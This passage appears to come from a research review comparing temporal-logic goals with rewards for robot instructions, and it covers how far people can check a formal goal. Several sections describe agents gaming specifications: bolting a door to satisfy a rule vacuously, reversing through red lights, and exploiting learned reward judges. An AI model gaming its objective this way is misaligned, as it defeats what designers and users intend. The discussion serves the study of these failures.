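An "if" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so the rule "if the door opens, ring the bell" holds in every run in which the door stays shut. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If the door is shut and only the agent can open it, the shortest plan that satisfies the rule is to do nothing, which may be fine. But if a shopkeeper wants to know when customers arrive, the agent can also satisfy the rule by bolting the door. Adding ◇door_open, which requires the door to open at some point, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can open the door once, ring the bell and then bolt it.

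Rewards can fail in the same way or in the opposite way. If the agent loses 1 point for each unannounced opening, it can get the maximum reward of 0 by keeping the door shut. If it instead gains 1 point for each ring after an opening, it does best by opening and shutting the door all day.

Missing brackets can also make a rule too easy to satisfy. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with a robot that must never enter a busy conference room, and print the rule as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. Under the usual conventions, □ applies only to C_busy, so the formula requires only that the robot be outside the room at the start if the room is busy forever. Their robot starts in a storage room, so it satisfies the printed rule even if it later walks into a meeting. They clearly mean □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

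### Effects that nobody named

Whether a route satisfies a formula depends only on the labels along it. Suppose a vase blocks the doorway on the map with the door, so that the robot must knock it over to take the 8-step route but can avoid it by taking the 12-step route. Without a proposition for the vase, both routes satisfy ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen, and the planner returns the shorter one. A reward of 1 for arriving also leaves out the vase.

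An engineer can add □¬vase_broken to forbid breaking a vase, but can't list everything in a home that a robot might damage. A general rule against moving anything the instruction doesn't mention wouldn't need such a list. Luo and colleagues tried something close to this rule by setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudge the other drawers. A formula that strictly enforced the rule would forbid those runs too.

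### Detectors that report success

A reward machine keeps track of a task's progress, so one wrong label can affect everything that follows. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways for an agent to estimate the machine's state when it can't be sure of the labels:

- Accept the detector's best guess at each step.
- Keep a probability for each machine state, and treat the detector's readings as independent.
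- Train a network to estimate the machine state from everything the agent has seen so far.

In a driving task, the agent has to collect a package without running a red light, but its camera faces only forward. An agent using the first method learned to reverse through the junction, even on red. It couldn't see the light while reversing, and the light was red less than half the time, so the best guess was always that it had broken no rule. Agents using the other two methods faced the light and waited for green.

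The second method failed in a task where the agent must make sure that three chores are done in a kitchen before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent can't see which until it goes in. The method treats every step outside as a new one-third chance, so its estimate that a given chore is done after t steps is

1 − (2/3)ᵗ

After 10 steps, the estimated probability for each chore is 98%, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. The estimate for all three chores is about 95%, while the true probability is 1 in 27, or about 4%. The agent wandered around outside and never did the chores.

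The third method worked in every task and performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. However, it needs training data that record the machine's state for that task, and these are hard to collect for a new instruction. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* covers a harder case, in which the agent must also learn the machine from noisy labels. Its method, Prob-IRM, favours machines that explain the runs with the least uncertain labels, and its agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

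All the agents in the 2024 study received the true reward during training, so the faulty estimates alone were enough to mislead them. Li and colleagues' later method, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, has the agent calculate its own reward from a learned detector. If the agent finds a place where the detector wrongly detects a red triangle, nothing in its training will correct it. The method still scored well by the true labels, whereas the agent trained with the direct reward model in DrawerWorld earned high predicted reward but almost no true reward.

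### What a correctness guarantee covers

Model checking is a standard way to prove that a system is correct. As Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a program explores every possible run of a model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that doesn't. For a robot's plan, a successful proof establishes that

every run of the plan in the model M, labelled by L, satisfies φ

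The proof doesn't establish that M matches the building, that L matches the rooms, or that φ is what the person meant. If someone has put a sofa in the corridor, M is wrong and the robot may get stuck. If L misses the kitchen or the translator left out □¬kitchen, the 4-step route through the kitchen passes the check. The robot then reaches the living room but disobeys the instruction, even though the proof contains no mistake.

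### Do formal goals fail more safely?

Supporters of formal goals can point to errors that stop the agent before it moves. Whether this happens depends on the error.

| Error | Planner with a formula | Learner with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| No behaviour satisfies the goal | Stops and reports that no plan exists | Does whatever scores highest |
| The map shows a locked door as open | Fails visibly when the robot tries the door | Can learn another route by trial and error |
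| The goal omits the kitchen | Passes as success | Passes as success |
| The detector misses the kitchen | Passes as success | Passes as success |
| A rule's condition never arises | Passes unless someone checks for it | Passes as success |

An error that makes a formula too strict tends to stop the agent, while one that makes it too weak tends to let the wrong behavior count as success. Many translation errors do not stop the agent. Most of *NeuroNL2LTL*'s wrong formulas passed every automatic check, although some of them would be impossible to satisfy in a particular building. The advantage of formal goals is therefore limited to certain errors. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

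Another argument for formal goals is that an agent has nothing more to gain once a run satisfies the formula, whereas a reward for getting closer or going faster always leaves room for improvement. But this advantage comes from having an upper limit, which rewards can have too, and a limit doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. Robometer's score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, yet the agent still learned to exploit it during training.

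### Remedies

**For formulas**, a vacuity check can detect a plan that satisfies the bell rule by keeping the door bolted. After finding a plan, a program replaces ◇bell with "false" and tests the plan again. If □(door_open → false) still holds, the door never opens, so the bell doesn't affect whether the plan satisfies the rule. A check for formulas that are always true would miss this, because some runs violate the bell rule. The vacuity check also flags harmless cases, such as a fire rule on a day without a fire, so someone has to review the warnings. It can't detect a missing clause or an object the formula doesn't mention, such as the vase. A faulty detector needs a different remedy, such as a monitor that uses a separate sensor.

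**For handwritten rewards**, one approach is to make the agent uncertain about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer chose a kitchen penalty of 0.2 while testing on the map with the door open. With a discount factor of 0.95, any penalty above about 0.17 gives the same behaviour there, so the true penalty could just as well be 1. If the agent later learns that the door is locked, it can compare its options under both values:

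| True penalty | Return from the 12-step detour | Return through the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The detour falls short of the better option by at most 0.10, while the kitchen route could fall short by 0.66. A cautious agent therefore takes the detour, even though the kitchen route scores higher under the written reward. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many of their participants' rewards were right only in the easier layouts. But the agent can consider only the goals its designers thought to include, so this kind of uncertainty won't protect the vase if none of those goals includes it.

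Designers can also look for flaws in a reward before the robot encounters them. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which a proposed reward would cause bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. With simulated designers, it worked better than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. In one useful case, the reward led a self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. When a language model writes the reward as code, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses diagnostics from training to flag common faults while the model revises the reward.

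A stricter threshold helps learned judges with doubtful cases. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold would not have helped with the drawers, because RoboReward-8B gave correct-drawer and wrong-drawer runs the same average score of 0.95. Limiting the optimisation didn't solve that problem either, because Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stopping earlier therefore reduces both the failures and the improvement.

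Changing the reward worked better. After each simulated run, they put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position, produced new images and used Robometer to score them. Opening the wrong drawer then added almost nothing to the reward. Success rose as much as with the simulator's record, while wrong-drawer failures stayed at about 16%. The method needs a simulator during training, and it would make the vase problem worse because the new images would show an unbroken vase.

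They also suggest running the initial policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether the wrong ones score above the runs they compete with. This test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. On a real robot, a person can label the runs from video, but only for the kinds of failure that person has thought to look for.

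## Whether people can check a formal goal before the agent acts

A planner can guarantee that its plan satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches what the person meant, and automatic checks miss most wrong formulas. Supporters of intermediate languages answer that a person can read and correct the formula before the agent acts. This works only if the person understands what the formula permits and notices when that differs from what they meant.

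Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can check formal goals. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by humans. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### A test with capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran a test themselves, with 62 adults. Most came from a university's pool of volunteers, which includes the general public, and some came from formal-methods research groups. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed the starting positions and a set of STL rules for the blue team, and the question was whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. There were three possible answers, which also fit the original loop map if "winning" means reaching the living room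 without entering the kitchen:

| Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Arrive within 12 steps and never enter the kitchen | Valid |
| Arrive within 12 steps | Invalid, because some permitted routes lose |
| Arrive within 11 steps and never enter the kitchen | Invalid, because no plan can obey it |

Participants chose the correct answer 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the cases were valid.

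Participants did lean towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid rules, but most were wrong for rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the second row of the table, someone who sees that the 12-step detour obeys the rule and wins may never consider the 4-step route. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error in a safety check, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits the failure.

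The researchers presented the rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither text nor trees significantly improved accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score). The 13 participants who had it were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

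### Making people work through examples

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a standard teaching method, having people work with the material instead of only reading it. Their 55 participants judged ten sets of rules for a simpler game as either valid or invalid. The agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player.

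One group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing routes. The other two groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program checked each route and rejected any that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
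| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing took much longer and didn't reliably help. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate.

Even a correct drawing could mislead, because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. When the rules were invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. One participant found a better method, which was to imagine the robot trying to get caught and ask whether the rules would stop it.

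Suppose a translator is right 90% of the time and a reviewer with this level of accuracy judges 65% of both right and wrong formulas correctly. The reviewer approves 62% of the formulas, and 94% of those are right, compared with 90% without review. The reviewer also rejects 38%, and about five in six of those are right. Reviewing one's own short instruction should be easier than this game, so the results would probably be better in practice, but a reviewer still has to be quite accurate before the review is worth much.

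### Which operators people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The questions were short, and most concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Three misreadings matter most for someone checking a goal:

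- **Treating the end of an "until" as optional.** Readers with this misconception confuse "until" with "weak until", so they think ¬kitchen U living_room permits an agent that never leaves its starting cell.
- **Expecting an "until" to switch something off.** Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". In English this suggests that the motor then stops. The formula motor_on U at_destination lets it keep running.
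- **Supplying an "always" that isn't there.** A proposition without a temporal operator applies only to the present moment. A reader who misses this would approve ◇living_room ∧ ¬kitchen as a translation of the kitchen instruction, although the 4-step route satisfies it.

People made fewer mistakes when explaining a formula in English than when writing one. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by an overlapping group (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), found the same pattern among beginners and experts. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different questions, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column.

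| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2022 study | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL, 2022 study | 15% | 28% |
| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL, later study | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after the lecture, later study | 39% | 63% |
| Attendees of a symposium on temporal logic, later study | 20% | 34% |

This partly supports having a machine write the formula and a person read it, since reading a formula is easier than writing one. But specialists still misdescribed about one in five short formulas, and someone using a new robot at home is more like the students before their lecture than like a specialist.

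### How far these results apply to checking a translation

Supporters of formal goals can fairly object that capture the flag was a hard test. The rules had 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, while ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen has six. Participants also had to think about every plan the rules allowed. Someone checking a translation can ask the easier question of whether the formula means the same as their own sentence. The formula-to-English results are the closest evidence on this, and they are clearly better than 45%.

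Neither capture-the-flag study found that longer or more deeply nested rules were significantly harder, which weakens the objection a little. But all the rules were longer than the kitchen formula, so the studies don't show how well people would do with it.

Siu and colleagues argue that the harder question is more realistic, because an operator wants to know whether the rules will keep the robot out of trouble. A person may need to answer both questions. For example, someone who asks for three objectives in order could correctly read the formula as "don't touch a later objective early" and approve it without foreseeing that it leaves no route on this map.

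Expertise does not reliably prevent people from misreading formal specifications. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of Z, a language for specifying software, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when the symbols referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Most people who give instructions to robots will have neither the training nor the experience. This is also a weakness of the translator described earlier, which asks people for help when its answers vary.

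A better defence is that checking a formula need not mean reading it whole, or reading symbols at all.

### Correcting one clause at a time

In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), the language model pairs each fragment of the sentence with its translation in the formula. For the kitchen instruction, the pairs might be "go to the living room" with ◇living_room and "avoid the kitchen" with □¬kitchen. If the model dropped the second clause, the person could see that it had no matching formula. The person can add, change or delete pairs, and the model translates the sentence again using the corrected pairs.

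They tested this on 36 difficult sentences written by five experts. The tool turned one of them, "whenever a holds, b holds as well", into □(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold all the time. Changing the piece for "b holds as well" to begin with "implies" was enough to correct the whole formula.

The tool got 16 of the 36 sentences (44%) right at first, and 31 (86%) after at most three rounds of corrections per sentence. One of the remaining five probably had no right answer, since *LTLGuard* (2026), which reused the set, judged that it wasn't comprehensible English.

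However, the researchers made the corrections themselves, and they already had the experts' formulas. The experiment shows that a person who knows the correct formula can steer the model to it with small edits, but it doesn't measure how often a user would notice that a piece was wrong. Making the edits also takes some knowledge of the notation.

The intended meaning can be surprising, too, and only the person who wrote the sentence can confirm it. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert wanted b to hold either immediately or one step later. The tool required b to hold exactly two steps later, and many readers would expect it to hold at both of the next two steps.

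In nl2spec, the model still assembles the final formula, so the formula can be wrong even when every pair is right. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, a tool that removes this risk. A model splits the specification into smaller and smaller parts and translates each one, then an ordinary program combines the translations. The person checks each split and translation, but never the whole formula.

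SynthTL's developers argue that checking a complete formula can be as hard as writing it. This is easy to believe for their examples, descriptions of a hardware protocol whose formulas average 434 symbols. For one part of the protocol, the user had to check 96 small translations and correct 18 formulas and 11 splits. The formulas that needed correcting were about 3% as long as the full one. The developers ran this case study themselves, and it did not test how accurately other people check the pieces. For an instruction as short as the kitchen one, SynthTL would add little to what nl2spec does.

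### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation turns the formula back into English, so a person can compare two English sentences instead of a sentence and a formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, although it uses the method to generate test sentences, not to help reviewers. A program works through the formula and replaces each operator with a fixed phrase. For example, □φ becomes "always φ holds", and φ U ψ becomes "φ holds until ψ holds".

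For three possible translations of the kitchen instruction, a program of this kind could produce:

| Formula | Back-translation |
|---|---|
| ◇living_room | Eventually living room holds |
| ¬kitchen U living_room | Not kitchen holds until living room holds |
| ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen | Eventually living room holds, and always not kitchen holds |

The back-translated English is ugly, but a missing clause is easy to spot. Readers can also see the difference between the two readings of "avoid" if they think about what happens after arrival. However, the fixed phrases reintroduce the ambiguities of English. The back-translation of motor_on U at_destination contains the word "until", which leads people to expect the motor to stop.

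The indented text in the capture-the-flag study was a similar back-translation, and it didn't raise accuracy significantly. Hurley and colleagues left English versions out of their study, citing earlier findings that such wording encourages readers to use everyday reasoning where they need strict logic.

A language model can explain a formula in prose that is easier to read than fixed phrases. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* has models explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula came from, and also discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. But a model's explanation is less trustworthy as a check. Unlike a program given only the formula, a model that left out □¬kitchen by accident may still write that the robot will avoid the kitchen, because that is in the original sentence.

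### Judging example runs

A system can also avoid showing the formula, and ask the person about behaviour instead. It takes two candidate formulas, finds a run on which they disagree and asks whether the run is acceptable. Two runs are enough to separate the three formulas in the last table:

| Run | ◇living_room | ¬kitchen U living_room | ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4-step route through the kitchen | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
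| The detour, then a visit to the kitchen | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the person rejects the second run, that one question leaves only the stricter reading. If they accept it, asking about the first run settles which of the other two they meant. The person doesn't need to know any logic, and the question concerns a case they may not have considered when they spoke. This also addresses the problem Hurley's participants had, because the program finds the awkward example so the person doesn't have to.

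*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a system that narrows down the meaning of a command by having the user judge examples. The user types a command such as "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a simulated robot through it once. The command and demonstration still fit several meanings, including taking any one item or taking every red item. LtlTalk then shows the robot picking up a green triangle in a world where that is the only item at (7,4). If the user rejects this, LtlTalk rules out "any one item". Most of the tasks tested needed fewer than four such judgements.

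Prasad and colleagues use a similar method, PICK, to check formulas written by language models. PICK deliberately adds candidates that contain common misconceptions, so that the questions test for them. In a study with people who knew almost no LTL, the median number of runs they had to judge was 8 with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. These numbers measure effort, not how often people ended up with the right formula. Even 8 judgements is a lot to ask for a command as simple as sending a robot to the living room.

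These methods can fail if the right formula isn't among the candidates. PICK reports a problem if the person's answers rule out every candidate, but a wrong candidate can survive if no question exposes it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reduces this risk by starting from every formula up to a certain size, which can mean millions. Each answer removes the formulas that conflict with it. In tests on 36 target formulas, the system found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. It started with ten labelled runs and needed about six more on average, or between two and three more when it asked only about runs that were possible in a given environment.

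A program played the person in these tests and labelled every run correctly. The method is unforgiving of a person who doesn't, because one wrong label removes the right formula for good. If someone judges each run correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through 16 runs without a mistake is

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

The system would lose the right formula more than half the time. It could ask some questions twice, but it would then ask more questions overall.

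Mendoza and colleagues object instead that runs of a complicated specification are themselves hard to judge. This is plausible for a hardware protocol with many signals changing at once, but much less plausible for a robot moving around a flat.

### Reward code, programs and rehearsals

These human studies show that people are worse at checking temporal logic than its supporters assumed. None of them compares a formula with reward code, a program or a trained policy, so they don't show whether people would be better at checking anything else.

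The closest evidence on whether people can check rewards is discouraging. In the study by Booth and colleagues described earlier, about half of the participants designed a reward that failed in at least one layout. Designing a reward differs from reviewing one, but both require predicting what an optimiser will do with it. To check the kitchen reward, a reviewer has to work out whether the penalty c is large enough, a step that checking the formula doesn't require.

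Programs may be easier to check for people who can code, since they can read them one line at a time. Branches that rarely run, such as the one for the locked door, are hard to check. Liang and colleagues claim that such programs are easy to read. Siu and colleagues found that similar claims about temporal logic had not been tested, and this claim needs the same kind of test.

A simulated rehearsal is the easiest check for a reviewer, because anyone can see a robot enter the kitchen. But each rehearsal covers only one situation. If a policy behaves well in 20 rehearsals drawn at random from the situations it will face, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rehearsals without a failure, and few people would watch them all. A formula covers every route at once, if the reviewer reads it correctly.

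Research on explanations of other AI systems gives little reason to trust a reviewer's sense of understanding. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kandul and colleagues, which found that people performed very poorly even when explanations increased their trust and sense of understanding.

In a fair comparison, researchers would put the same mistake, such as leaving out a ban on entering the kitchen, into a formula, a reward function, a program and a policy. They would then measure how often people caught the mistake in each, how long people took, and how often people rejected a correct version.
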